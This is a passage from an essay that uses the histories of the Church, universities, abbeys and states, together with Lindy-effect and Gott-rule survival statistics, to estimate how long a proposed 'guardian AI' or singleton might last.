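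The Catholic Church has kept the papacy, a way of ordaining clergy, a set of sacraments and the core of its creed. But it lost much of the Christian world in the split with the eastern churches, usually dated to 1054, and in the Reformation in the 16th century. From 1378 to 1417, two and later three men claimed to be pope, each with his own cardinals and supporters among Europe's rulers.

A church council at Constance ended that dispute by deposing two claimants, accepting the resignation of the third and electing a new pope. To do so, it claimed authority over popes, a claim that later popes rejected. The Church survived one of its worst crises by using a power that its rules would not normally allow. Designers who try to close every loophole in a guardian AI's rules might also prevent this kind of rescue.

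The Catholic Church did not need territory to survive. The popes ruled a large part of central Italy from the eighth century until 1870, when Italian troops took Rome. They then had no state until a 1929 treaty created Vatican City, which covers about 44 hectares. A database of states would record the end of the Papal States in 1870, but the Church kept appointing bishops.

The Church's teaching has changed as well. Medieval councils condemned lending at interest, and one of them, at Vienne in 1311–12, treated defending it as heresy. By the 19th century Rome was telling priests not to trouble Catholics who charged moderate interest. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the view that people should be free to choose their religion by the light of reason, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a human right. Catholic theologians generally call such changes a development of doctrine,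 while critics call some of them reversals. The Church kept its most basic beliefs but came to permit some things it had once condemned, so its age should not much reassure founders who want a guardian to enforce particular values for 2,000 years.

### Universities

Universities are the other standard example, thanks to a count by Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal* reports his count as 75 Western institutions that date from before 1520 and survive intact, 60 of them universities. Later editions of Kerr's book *The Uses of the University* give about 85 institutions, including 70 universities. The non-universities include the Catholic Church, several Swiss cantons and the parliaments of Britain, Iceland and the Isle of Man.

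Universities make up about four-fifths of the total in both versions, partly because Kerr counted each university separately but the whole Catholic Church as one institution. If he had counted each diocese, most of the list would be churches. The list also omits Engelberg and Disentis, two Western monasteries that were founded before 1520 and are still open. Kerr asked for unbroken histories, but he included Iceland's parliament, which the Danish king abolished in 1800 and which did not meet again until 1845.

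More importantly, Kerr's count omits the universities that closed. Frankfurt an der Oder opened in 1506, before Kerr's 1520 cut-off. Manchester University's *18th Century German Universities* records that it closed in 1811 and that what remained of it moved to Breslau. Bützow, founded later, lasted only from 1758 to 1789. Without the number of universities that existed in 1520, Kerr's count can't give a survival rate, let alone show that universities outlast other institutions.

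A university can also stay open without doing what it is for. De la Croix and Morault write that after the Scientific Revolution many of the old universities, especially in southern Europe, seem to have fallen into an "intellectual coma". They kept their names and charters for generations while adding little to knowledge. They were also hard to change. In a 1980 lecture, published as *The Failure of Academic Reform in the United States and Western Europe*, Kerr (1981) called the preceding two decades probably the greatest period of attempted reform since the founding of Bologna in the 12th century. An institution that resists reform so well may also resist abolition, but its survival is less valuable if it has stopped doing its job.

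### What the survivors have in common

Only the companies and the abbeys have enough data to estimate a hazard rate. The next table again treats each rate as constant, and its single-cause rows assume that nothing else could end the institution.

| Group | Hazard per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies, all endings | 5.8% | 12 years | practically none |
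| Listed companies, bankruptcy and liquidation only | 0.46% | 150 years | 40% |
| Abbeys, all closures | 0.18% | 385 years | 70% |
| Abbeys, agency problems only | 0.06% | 1,200 years | 89% |

Even if Goertzel's 200-year guardian were as durable as an abbey, which would be a good result, it would have about a one-in-nine chance of failing through agency problems alone. Abbeys had elections and inspectors to limit those problems.

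The abbeys, the Church, the old universities and the family firms all serve needs that change slowly, such as worship, teaching and shelter. They have a settled way of replacing their leaders, and most train newcomers for years. They also tend to allow a good deal of change while keeping their old names. Most listed companies, by contrast, have owners who can sell at any time and may want a merger.

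These features don't guarantee survival. All 150 abbey foundations followed the Rule of St Benedict, and 125 of them closed. The university at Frankfurt an der Oder had professors, degrees and a charter, much like the universities that survived it. A feature that survivors and failures share can't explain why some of them lasted and others didn't. It might still explain why abbeys as a group outlasted companies, but the two also differed in wealth, legal protection and how fast their surroundings changed.

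To find out whether monastic government itself made a difference, researchers would need similar institutions that came under different kinds of control for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The Norman Conquest of England in 1066 comes close, because it transferred a vast amount of land to new lords. *Ora et Guberna*, a study of the Rule's economic effects in medieval England, compares estates that had secular lords in 1066. Those that Benedictine monasteries owned after the Conquest were more productive than those in secular hands, but this result did not hold up reliably when the researchers left out ambiguous cases. It also doesn't show how long the monasteries lasted.

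## Does long survival predict longer survival?

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some old things to outlast newer ones. Most people would expect the Catholic Church to outlast a company that went public last year, for example, and many would give the Church's age as their reason. It is uncertain how far institutions show this tendency. Where they do, age is mostly a proxy for facts about the institution that we could often learn directly. A new guardian AI would be too new for its age to be evidence that it will last.

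### From comedians to survival curves

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians used to meet. In a 1964 article, Albert Goldman described their theory that a television comedian had a fixed stock of material, so frequent appearances would shorten a career. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot more or less reversed this in 1982. In his version, however much work a person has produced, they will on average produce the same amount again. Nassim Taleb's *Antifragile* (2012) extended the idea to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan. Taleb wrote that a book that has been in print for 40 years can be expected to stay in print for another 40, and that if it survives ten more years, it can then be expected to last another 50.

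Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, notes that the term "Lindy effect" still has no agreed definition. In the broad sense, the expected time remaining rises with age, by any amount. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, calls this anti-ageing. In the narrow versions, either the mean or the median time remaining always equals the age.

A narrow version of the claim, that the mean time remaining at age t is always p times t, determines the whole survival function S(t). The mean time remaining is the area under S beyond t, divided by S(t), so that area must equal p × t × S(t). Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives a hazard rate of (1 + 1/p)/t, which halves whenever the age doubles. The survival function is then a Pareto curve, S(t) = (t₀/t)^α, where t₀ is the starting age and α is 1 + 1/p. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) adapts Eliazar's version of this derivation to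 model how long signals from alien technology might last.

If the mean time remaining equals the age, then p is 1 and the exponent is 2. Taleb, in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, considers this value reasonable. If the median time remaining equals the age, the chance of surviving halves each time the age doubles, which gives an exponent of 1. The two rules can't both hold for the same thing, because with an exponent of 2 the median time remaining is only 41% of the age, and with an exponent of 1 the mean time remaining is infinite.

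The table compares the two curves with a constant hazard of 0.5% a year.

| Chance of lasting | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another 100 years, from age 100 | 25% | 50% | 61% |
| Another 100 years, from age 500 | 69% | 83% | 61% |
| Another 900 years, from age 100 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Another 900 years, from age 500 | 13% | 36% | 1% |

### Survival as evidence of robustness

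Taleb links the effect to things that grow stronger under stress, as an institution might by learning from each crisis. Ord shows that the effect can also arise when nothing grows stronger.

Suppose an institution has a constant hazard k, but we don't know its size and consider every value from 0 up to some maximum K equally likely. If we knew k, the chance of survival to age t would be e^(−kt). Since we don't, we have to average e^(−kt) over all the values from 0 to K. The result is:

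S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

As t grows, e^(−Kt) shrinks towards zero and S(t) approaches 1/(Kt). This is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, so in the long run the median time remaining equals the age.

If K is 1% a year, for example, the average hazard is 0.5%. An institution with a known hazard of 0.5% would have a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but with the uncertain hazard the chance is 10%. Under the uncertain hazard, a new institution has an even chance of lasting about 159 years, while one that has already lasted 1,000 years has an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

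The institution's survival to age 1,000 suggests that its yearly risk of ending is low, because at a risk of 1% it would have had less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting that long. The institution itself is no sturdier than it was on its first day. Ord calls this an evidential increase in robustness, as opposed to a causal one.

The same arithmetic applies to a group whose members have different hazards. Imagine equal numbers of listed companies and Benedictine abbeys, all founded in the same year, with the constant annual hazards estimated earlier, 5.8% for companies and 0.18% for abbeys. The hazard for the whole group starts at about 3% a year, falls to 0.5% after 50 years and reaches 0.2% after a century. By then nearly all the companies have gone, so a survivor is almost certainly an abbey. Someone who already knew which members were abbeys would learn nothing more about their chances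 of survival from their age.

Taleb holds that the Lindy effect applies at every level of detail, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Ord disagrees, citing radioactive isotopes as a counterexample. A sample of many isotopes shows the effect, because the unstable ones decay first, but no single isotope shows it.

Long survival can predict longer survival even when every institution in a group is wearing out. If each institution's hazard grows in proportion to its age, and we are equally unsure how steep that growth is, the survival curve has a tail with an exponent of 2. The mean time remaining then approaches the institution's current age, as in Taleb's example of the book. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as human mortality does in later life.

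Early failures remove the weakest members of a group, which lowers the group's hazard as it ages. Scheffer and colleagues found that the hazard for states rises even so, which means individual states may be ageing faster than the overall figures suggest.

Taleb later proposed another mechanism, which Ord summarises. In this model, all things start equally healthy, and their health then drifts up and down at random. Each ends when its health first falls below a threshold. Those that survive to an old age have usually drifted far above the threshold. The resulting curve has an exponent of ½, so the median time remaining is three times the current age.

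### The effect of a floor

Ord's result holds only if the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero, a condition that matters a great deal for a guardian. If we are certain that the hazard exceeds some minimum above zero, the survival curve eventually becomes exponential and the Lindy effect fades.

Suppose the hazard in the earlier example lies between 0.1% and 1% a year, instead of between 0 and 1%. The median time remaining is then about 375 years at age 1,000 and about 580 years at age 5,000. Without the 0.1% minimum, the median at age 5,000 would be 5,000 years. With it, the median can never exceed 693 years, the half-life at a hazard of 0.1%.

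If a guardian's builders removed every cause of failure except one, and that one had a fixed 0.1% chance of occurring each year, the guardian's expected remaining life would never be much longer than the lifespan of a typical abbey, however long it had already served. A long record can show that an institution's yearly risk of failure is close to its minimum, but it doesn't reduce that minimum.

### Gott's Copernican argument

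The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same Pareto curve without considering hazards. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If it did, the Wall would stand for between a third of its current age and three times that age again, or about 2.7 to 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

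Gott calls this the Copernican principle, after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) usually works with 95% confidence. There is a 95% chance that a randomly timed observation falls in the middle 95% of a thing's existence, in which case the time remaining is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. More generally, the chance that something lasts for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y), which is the Pareto curve with an exponent of 1.

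The rule has passed several tests. Gott published it on 27 May 1993, when 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within their 95% intervals. *Marisol* had been running for seven days and lasted ten more, while *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. The rule's predictions held for 295 of them and failed for 17, with one case still open in 2007.

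These results don't show that long survival predicts longer survival. If every play ran for exactly 100 days, about 95% of those in progress on a random date would be in the middle 95% of their run, so Gott's intervals would be right about 95% of the time. Yet the older plays would have less time left, the reverse of the Lindy effect.

Ord proves that if we estimate throughout each thing's existence that it will last as long again as it already has, half the estimates will be too high and half too low, whatever the true pattern of lifespans. The estimates are therefore well calibrated, but they can still be very inaccurate. Gott's rule is well calibrated even for people. He calculated that 96% of everyone alive in 1993 would die within the predicted interval.

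A study has to compare old and young cases to show that age itself is informative. Gott cites one by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who studied 2,256 leaders and found that time already in power was the most reliable predictor of how much longer they would stay. The Chinese emperors' reigns, by contrast, ended at a constant rate, however long they had already lasted.

### Caves's dogs

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, challenged Gott to a bet. He had collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet $1,000 that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six had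 died and that he would have won every bet.

Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog or to the whole sample, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. Caves accepts the first part but thinks it makes the rule useless for prediction. Someone who knows only that a dog is alive can say it is equally likely to be in either half of its life. If they learn that the dog is 14, they should start from what they know about how long dogs live, rule out every lifespan under 14 years and leave the relative odds of the longer ones unchanged.

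Part of the dispute is about probability theory. Gott starts with a "vague prior" that weights each possible lifespan T by 1/T, so that every order of magnitude is equally likely. He then multiplies by another 1/T, because the longer a thing lasts, the smaller the chance of observing it at any particular age. Caves objects that a randomly timed visit is also more likely to find a long-lasting thing in progress, which adds a factor of T and cancels Gott's second 1/T. Caves concludes that Gott's rule works only if the initial weights are 1/T², which he takes to mean having no idea of the relevant time scale. Gott replies that if the time scale is unknown, the weights are still 1/T after the correction for long-lasting things.

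Caves thinks that human institutions nearly always have a recognisable time scale, such as the 30 years of a generation, over which their managers and supporters change. He uses the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, to show how much this time scale affects estimates of survival. Gott's rule gives the journal a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years and a 20% chance of lasting another 492. A constant one-in-60 chance of closing each year gives 13% and 0.03%. If the yearly chance of closing falls with age but still depends on the 60-year scale, the figures are about 30% and 3%. Caves claims only that some such time scale belongs in the estimate, not that 60 years is the right one.

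The rule still has defenders. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park full of alien geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. If one has been going for ten minutes and another for ten years, it seems reasonable to expect the second to continue for longer. But the visitor knows nothing else about geysers, and Monton and Kierland agree with Gott that real data about lifespans should take precedence over the rule. Caves, on the other side, calls the rule the best available when no time scale can be found. The two sides therefore disagree less about how to use the rule than about how to derive it.

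### A new guardian and an old institution

For a guardian AI that has been running for one year, Gott's 95% interval for the time remaining is about nine days to 39 years. For an institution that has existed for 750 years, it is about 19 to 29,000 years. By the same method, the chance of lasting another 200 years is 0.5% for the guardian and 79% for the institution.

The rule predicts a short life for a new institution, however well its founders designed it. By Gott's own standards, it probably shouldn't be applied to a new guardian. Gott would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. People who ask in a guardian's first year how long it will last are in much the same position.

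Even a rough idea of what the guardian resembles would change the answer. Ciliberti's hazard for empires would make its chance of lasting another 200 years about a hundred times what Gott's rule gives, while the typical hazard for constitutions would put it well below Gott's figure. Ord's model also predicts longer survival for young institutions than Gott's rule does. In the example with a maximum hazard of 1%, the median remaining life of a new institution is 159 years, and the median comes close to the institution's age only after several centuries.

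The rule also assumes that the thing will end. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object to this assumption in Gott's predictions about the human race. It is just as contentious for a singleton, which Bostrom thinks might be perpetually stable. Gott defends the assumption with the example of *Cats*, which advertised itself as "Now and Forever". If the show ran forever, nearly everyone would see it when it was almost as old as the universe, so the audiences of 1993 would be extraordinarily unusual for seeing it so early. That argument depends on treating the present as a random moment in something's lifetime, which is hard to do for a guardian at its launch.

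### Whose age should count?

"One year old" might describe the running system, but its design is older, and the idea behind it is older still, going back about 2,500 years if we count the Roman dictatorship. The next table applies Gott's rule to all three, assuming for illustration that the design is ten years old.

| What we count | Age | 95% interval for time remaining | Chance of another 200 years |
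|---|---|---|---|
| The running system | 1 year | 9 days to 39 years | 0.5% |
| Its design | 10 years | 3 months to 390 years | 5% |
| The idea of an emergency guardian | 2,500 years | 64 to 97,500 years | 93% |

A supporter could choose the last row and a critic the first, which is the reference class tennis that Yudkowsky complained about. We can't apply the rule to everything at once either. *Against the Copernicans* (Brian Weatherson, 2007) shows this with two plays that opened at different times, and the argument also applies to a guardian. Suppose the guardian is one year old and the organisation that runs it is 50. The state of affairs in which both exist is also one year old, so the rule gives "the guardian exists in 200 years" and "both exist in 200 years" the same probability. This implies that if the guardian survives, the organisation is certain to survive too, which is absurd.

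A forecast of how long a protection will last should use the age of whatever would have to fail for the protection to stop. In 1800 the Rule of St Benedict was about 1,250 years old, and Gott's rule would have given it an 86% chance of lasting another 200 years. It did last that long, but the mass closures of German abbeys were only two years away, and monks who had relied on the Rule's age would have badly misjudged their own house's prospects. The idea of guardianship could likewise outlive many failed guardians.

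Replacing parts makes the choice harder. If engineers install a new version of the guardian every year and the work continues without a break, the arrangement has a longer record than any single version. But each new version may have faults the old ones didn't. A century of safe operation is therefore good evidence about the parts that stayed the same and weaker evidence about the rest.

### Why knowledge of the workings should come first

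Gott's estimates of how much longer Bill Clinton would be president show how other information can improve a prediction based only on time already served. In May 1993 Clinton had been in office for 127 days. That figure alone gave a 95% interval of 3 to 4,953 more days. Data on how long earlier presidents had served narrowed the interval to between 72 and 4,295 days. Election dates, the two-term limit and the past rates of re-election, death and removal narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served 2,795 more days.

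Goertzel's AI Nanny would also have a term limit of 200 years. At age 150, by Gott's rule, it would have an even chance of lasting at least another 150. Anyone who knew about the planned handover would expect it to last at most 50 more years, and would regard anything longer as a malfunction.

Current information about an institution can also matter more than its age. Caves argues that the balance sheet of a play or a journal is a much better guide to its prospects than its opening date. For a guardian, the equivalent might be test results, records of near misses or evidence that its goals have drifted. People should worry more about a 300-year-old guardian with worsening results than about a new one with good results.

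Founders still have reason to doubt their own account of how a guardian works, since they may have overlooked a cause of failure. The guardian's survival would test that account, but slowly. Suppose the builders believe the hazard is 0.1% a year and sceptics believe it is 1%. One year without failure favours the builders' figure by a factor of only about 1.009. The guardian would have to run for about 256 years before its survival alone favoured their figure by ten to one, which is longer than Goertzel's nanny is supposed to exist.

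## Are states killed by conquest or by internal breakdown?

Outside force destroyed most of the recognised states that died between 1816 and 1945. Since 1946, insiders have removed most of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally. Nobody has a comparable count of causes for the older empires and kingdoms that supply most of the data on lifespans. The share due to conquest matters because a guardian AI that was a singleton would have no rival to conquer it, and would face only the remaining causes.

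### States since 1816

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of the question. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so a state had about a 0.5% chance of disappearing in a given year. That gives a mean lifespan of around 200 years, close to Arbesman's figure for ancient empires.

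Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced, and some of it to nuclear weapons and growing trade. Peaceful endings, such as the unification of Germany and the break-up of Czechoslovakia, have since far outnumbered violent ones, according to a passage by Fazal quoted in The Weaker Party's *what's the difference?* (2022). The share of state deaths caused by conquest therefore depends heavily on the period.

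The answer also depends on how state death is defined. Fazal doesn't count a revolution as a state death if the country stays independent, however completely the old government collapses. Her figures therefore don't measure how often states broke down from within.

Another difficulty is deciding which states to count. The standard list, from the Correlates of War project, has only 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, because it requires a state to have hosted senior diplomats from both Britain and France. Fazal added more from treaties in British and French archives. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, drop the diplomatic test and instead require a population of at least 10,000, autonomy, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant powers. They count 482 states between 1816 and 2016. *Before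 Colonization*, in the Asian Review of Books, cites their later book for the number that existed in 1820, about 219. Since fewer than 200 states exist today, more than 280 of the 482 have ended.

The older list left out the states in most danger. Fazal found that African and Asian countries with only commercial treaties were more likely to die than those where the imperial powers kept consulates and embassies. A list that counts only states hosting embassies will therefore make conquest look rarer than it was. In *Before Colonization*, Butcher (2025) describes what happened to the omitted states under European colonialism as "mass state death".

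Butcher and Griffiths sort endings into colonisation, conquest or annexation, voluntary unification, dissolution, partition by outsiders, and "other", but their codebook doesn't give a total for each category. The dates it gives are heavily clustered. The second version of their dataset added 120 states, of which 56 ended between 1880 and 1911, mostly as European powers took over Africa and Southeast Asia. Another twelve were small German states that ended in 1866, the year Prussia took control of northern Germany. The sample so contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, as with the abbey closures of 1802 and 1803.

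About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of revival. Gianyar, a small kingdom on Bali, appears three times in the Butcher and Griffiths list, with gaps of seven and ten years. If a guardian disappeared for that long, the catastrophe it was meant to prevent could happen before it returned.

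*How States Die* (Lemke, 2025) uses a broader definition that covers any state-like body controlling a populated territory, whether or not other countries recognise it. Under this definition, Somalia died in 1991, although nobody conquered it. Lemke finds that stronger states were no less likely to die and that victory in war was not associated with longer survival. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing the book, points to its evidence that defeat raises the risk of death. The two findings are compatible because losing a war can kill a state even if winning one does not make it safer.

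Fazal likewise found only a weak link between power and survival. A state's position between two rivals predicted its death better than its power did, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. These studies don't show whether strength would protect a guardian that nobody could challenge, because every state in them had neighbours that could threaten it, alone or together.

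### Dictators and premodern crises

The answer is different if we count rulers instead of states. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, and assassins 20. Foreign intervention removed only 16, about 5%.

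A coup usually replaces the ruler but leaves the state, and often the regime, in place. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) calculate that treating every change of leader as a change of regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50%. According to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, democracy followed only a fifth of autocratic leaders' exits from office between 1950 and 2012, and a tenth of exits by successful coup.

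Foreign conquerors are more likely to abolish a state than insiders are, because insiders usually want to run it. This difference and the decline of conquest after 1945 probably explain much of the contrast between Fazal's results and Svolik's. Svolik's count may be more relevant to a guardian AI, because a takeover by its operators would be a failure even if the machine kept running.

There is little evidence on what ended premodern states. MOROS does not yet record causes for most of its entries, though Kemp hopes to add them by surveying experts and reviewing the literature. The Seshat team has begun a database of societies in crisis. Peter Turchin, one of Seshat's founders, reports in *End Times* (2023) that three-quarters of the first hundred or so crises led to revolution, civil war or both, and that 60% ended in the death of the state. The 60% figure combines states that were conquered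 with states that fell apart. It also covers only societies already in serious trouble, so it excludes healthy states that a stronger neighbour overran.

### Why a single cause misleads

Even complete records might not divide neatly into conquest and breakdown. The western Roman Empire, the best-known example, suffered both invasion and civil war. Goths sacked Rome in 410, and Vandals captured Carthage in 439, which took some of the western government's richest sources of tax revenue. But Roman armies had also spent much of the previous two centuries fighting each other over the throne, and the court killed two of its best generals, Stilicho in 408 and Aetius in 454. Odoacer, who deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476, was an officer in the Roman army. Historians still disagree about whether the invaders or the civil wars mattered more, and the historian Alexander Demandt collected 210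 explanations for Rome's fall.

China's Ming dynasty is another hard case. In the standard chronology, the Manchus, from beyond the Great Wall, replaced it with their own Qing dynasty in 1644. But they took Beijing from a Chinese rebel army, not from the Ming. The rebels, led by Li Zicheng, had captured the city weeks earlier, and the emperor had hanged himself. A Ming general, Wu Sangui, then let the Manchus through the Wall and joined them against the rebels. Famine, unpaid soldiers and an empty treasury had all helped the rebellion grow. But years of war against the Manchus had helped empty the treasury, so the foreign threat was partly responsible for the internal weakness.

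A researcher could reasonably classify either case as conquest or breakdown. If most invaders succeed only against states that are already failing, a singleton gains less from having no invaders than one would expect from the conquest figures, but if states wear themselves out preparing for war, the singleton gains more.

### What removing conquest would be worth

Suppose states last 200 years on average, so their hazard is 0.5% a year, and conquest accounts for 60% of it, a share chosen only for illustration. Conquest then contributes 0.3% a year and everything else 0.2%. A state that nobody could conquer would last 1 / 0.002 = 500 years on average. In general, removing a share f of the hazard multiplies the mean lifespan by 1 / (1 − f).

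| Share of hazard removed | Hazard left per year | Mean lifespan | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 200 years | 37% | practically none |
| 60% | 0.2% | 500 years | 67% | practically none |
| 90% | 0.05% | 2,000 years | 90% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.005% | 20,000 years | 99% | 61% |
| 99.98% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 years | 99.98% | 99% |

Freedom from conquest would make an AI guardian much more likely to last Goertzel's 200-year term, but would barely improve its chance of lasting 10,000 years. This holds across a wide range of estimates for the share of state deaths caused by conquest. If the share were 40%, removing conquest would raise the mean lifespan from 200 years to 333, and if it were 80%, to 1,000. To reach a mean of a million years with the share at 60%, the guardian's builders would also have to remove 99.95% of the remaining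 hazard.

All of these figures assume that the causes are independent, so that removing conquest leaves the other risks unchanged. Rome and the Ming give reason to doubt this. If half of all conquests struck states that would have collapsed at about the same time anyway, removing conquest would save only the states in the other half. The hazard would fall to 0.35%, and the mean lifespan would be about 286 years instead of 500.

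Better records of why states ended would not be enough alone to determine whether the absence of rivals changes the other risks. The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that data on when and how things ended always fit some model with independent causes, even if the real causes were closely linked. We also need a theory of what rivals do, or cases of states that had none.

### Does rivalry keep states fit?

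In 1975 the sociologist Charles Tilly summed up one theory of how European states developed with the line "War made the state, and the state made war." Rulers needed money to fight their neighbours. To raise it they had to count their subjects, hire officials to tax them and bargain with the wealthy. Rulers who did this badly lost their territory to those who did it well. On this account, a state without rivals could let its tax system, army and administration decay, because nobody would take its territory.

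Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. If no new ones had formed in between, the hazard would be about 0.75% a year, higher than any of the estimates for empires. War may have made the surviving states stronger, but it eliminated most of the others. Because of survivorship bias, someone who studied only France, Britain and Prussia would conclude that rivalry is good for states.

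Outside Europe, war often failed to strengthen states. Butcher reports that in the nineteenth century war and trade led rulers to give up central control about as often as to tighten it. Griffiths (2025), in *Colonization*, says that in West Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia war and trade more often broke states up. Both attribute this to the difficulty of moving people, goods and ideas, which made direct rule expensive. So Tilly's mechanism, by which war strengthens states, seems to need conditions that much of the world lacked.

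The historian Walter Scheidel makes a related argument in *Escape from Rome* (2019). After the western empire fell, no one united most of Europe again, while China repeatedly reunited under a single empire. Scheidel thinks Europe's division eventually made it rich, because its rulers had to compete and because a thinker or merchant in trouble with one ruler could move to another country. Even if rivalry helps a whole region progress, any particular state in it may still fall.

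The decades since 1945 offer a partial test, because the threat of conquest fell sharply while other dangers remained. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that secure borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army against his neighbours. The sociologist Ann Hironaka found that the norm against conquest also helped prolong civil wars, since outsiders who could not take a country's territory backed factions within it, as South Africa did in Angola. Both findings are evidence that conquest and internal breakdown are linked, because less conquest seems to have meant more internal trouble. Hironaka's finding applies poorly to a singleton, which would have no foreign powers to arm its rebels.

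The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, expects a tyranny without rivals to last longer. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he looks at how totalitarian regimes have ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed from the top after Stalin and Mao died and successors with less faith in the system took over. Caplan thinks the example of richer and freer countries helped to weaken that faith. Under a totalitarian world government, neither the people nor their leaders would have such countries for comparison. He estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more, though he admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork.

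Caplan has only a handful of regimes to work from, and all of them had rivals. Still, his argument is at least partly compatible with Tilly's. Tilly explains why rivalry makes states competent, and Caplan explains why rivalry makes bad governments hard to sustain. A guardian with no rivals might therefore hold power longer and do its job worse.

In the example above, the mean lifespan without conquest would be 250 years if the loss of rivals doubled the internal hazard, and 1,000 years if it halved that hazard. Both are far below the 20,000 years that would follow from removing 99% of all hazard.

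### States with few rivals

No state has ruled the whole world, but a few went for long periods without a neighbour able to conquer them.

| State | Approximate dates | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Kingdom Egypt | 2686–2181 BC | 500 years | Provinces broke away from the centre |
| Icelandic Commonwealth | 930–1262 | 330 years | Civil war, then submission to Norway |
| Inca Empire | 1438–1533 | 95 years | Spanish conquest after a civil war |
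| Tokugawa Japan | 1603–1868 | 265 years | Domestic revolt after foreign pressure |

Their average is about 300 years, almost the same as the mean for Ciliberti's empires. We can't estimate a hazard rate from four hand-picked cases, and a different choice would change the average. But they show that a state can be nearly free of rivals and still end within a few centuries.

The Incas had defeated every serious opponent they knew of. Then an epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spanish, seems to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac, and two of his sons fought over the succession. Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, just as that war was ending.

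The shoguns, the military rulers of Tokugawa Japan, were better organised for staying in power. They made regional lords spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. From the 1630s they also barred Japanese people from travelling abroad and restricted European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. The country had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace, which fits Caplan's view that isolation helps a regime to last. But the shogunate fell far behind in military technology, as Tilly's theory would predict. When Americans arrived in warships in 1853 and demanded access to Japanese ports, the shogunate could not refuse. Its concessions discredited it at home, and within fifteen years the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, using modern weapons, had led its overthrow.

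In both countries the decisive challenge came from outside the area their rulers controlled or watched. A singleton covering the whole Earth would have no such outside, so Egypt and Iceland are closer comparisons. Deserts and the sea protected Old Kingdom Egypt, and no foreign army brought it down. Provincial governors had gradually made their posts hereditary and kept more of the revenue, and the central government lost control soon after the very long reign of Pepi II. A run of low Nile floods may have hastened the collapse, though Egyptologists disagree about how much. Rival dynasties then divided the country for more than a century.

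Iceland had no king or central executive. Several dozen chieftains shared power and met every summer at a national assembly to make laws and settle disputes. By the early thirteenth century a few families had acquired most of the chieftaincies, and they fought one another for about forty years. The Norwegian king recruited some of them as his followers, and from 1262 the Icelanders agreed to pay him tax in the hope of peace. Under Fazal's definition, this would count as a loss of independence to another state, but the Commonwealth had already stopped working. Power had become too concentrated, unlike in Egypt, where the provinces had gained power at the centre's expense.

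## Why do institutions decay from within?

Old Kingdom Egypt and the Icelandic Commonwealth broke down without an invader, and people have been trying to explain such endings for more than 2,000 years. Their theories describe endogenous decay, which is weakening caused by an institution's own workings. Some writers blame spoiled heirs, while others blame powerful officials, lobbies, inequality or the cost of running a complicated society. Nobody has shown that any one of these causes explains most endings. But the theories depend on different facts about people, so an institution without heirs might escape one kind of decay and still suffer from another.

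### Heirs who never knew the danger

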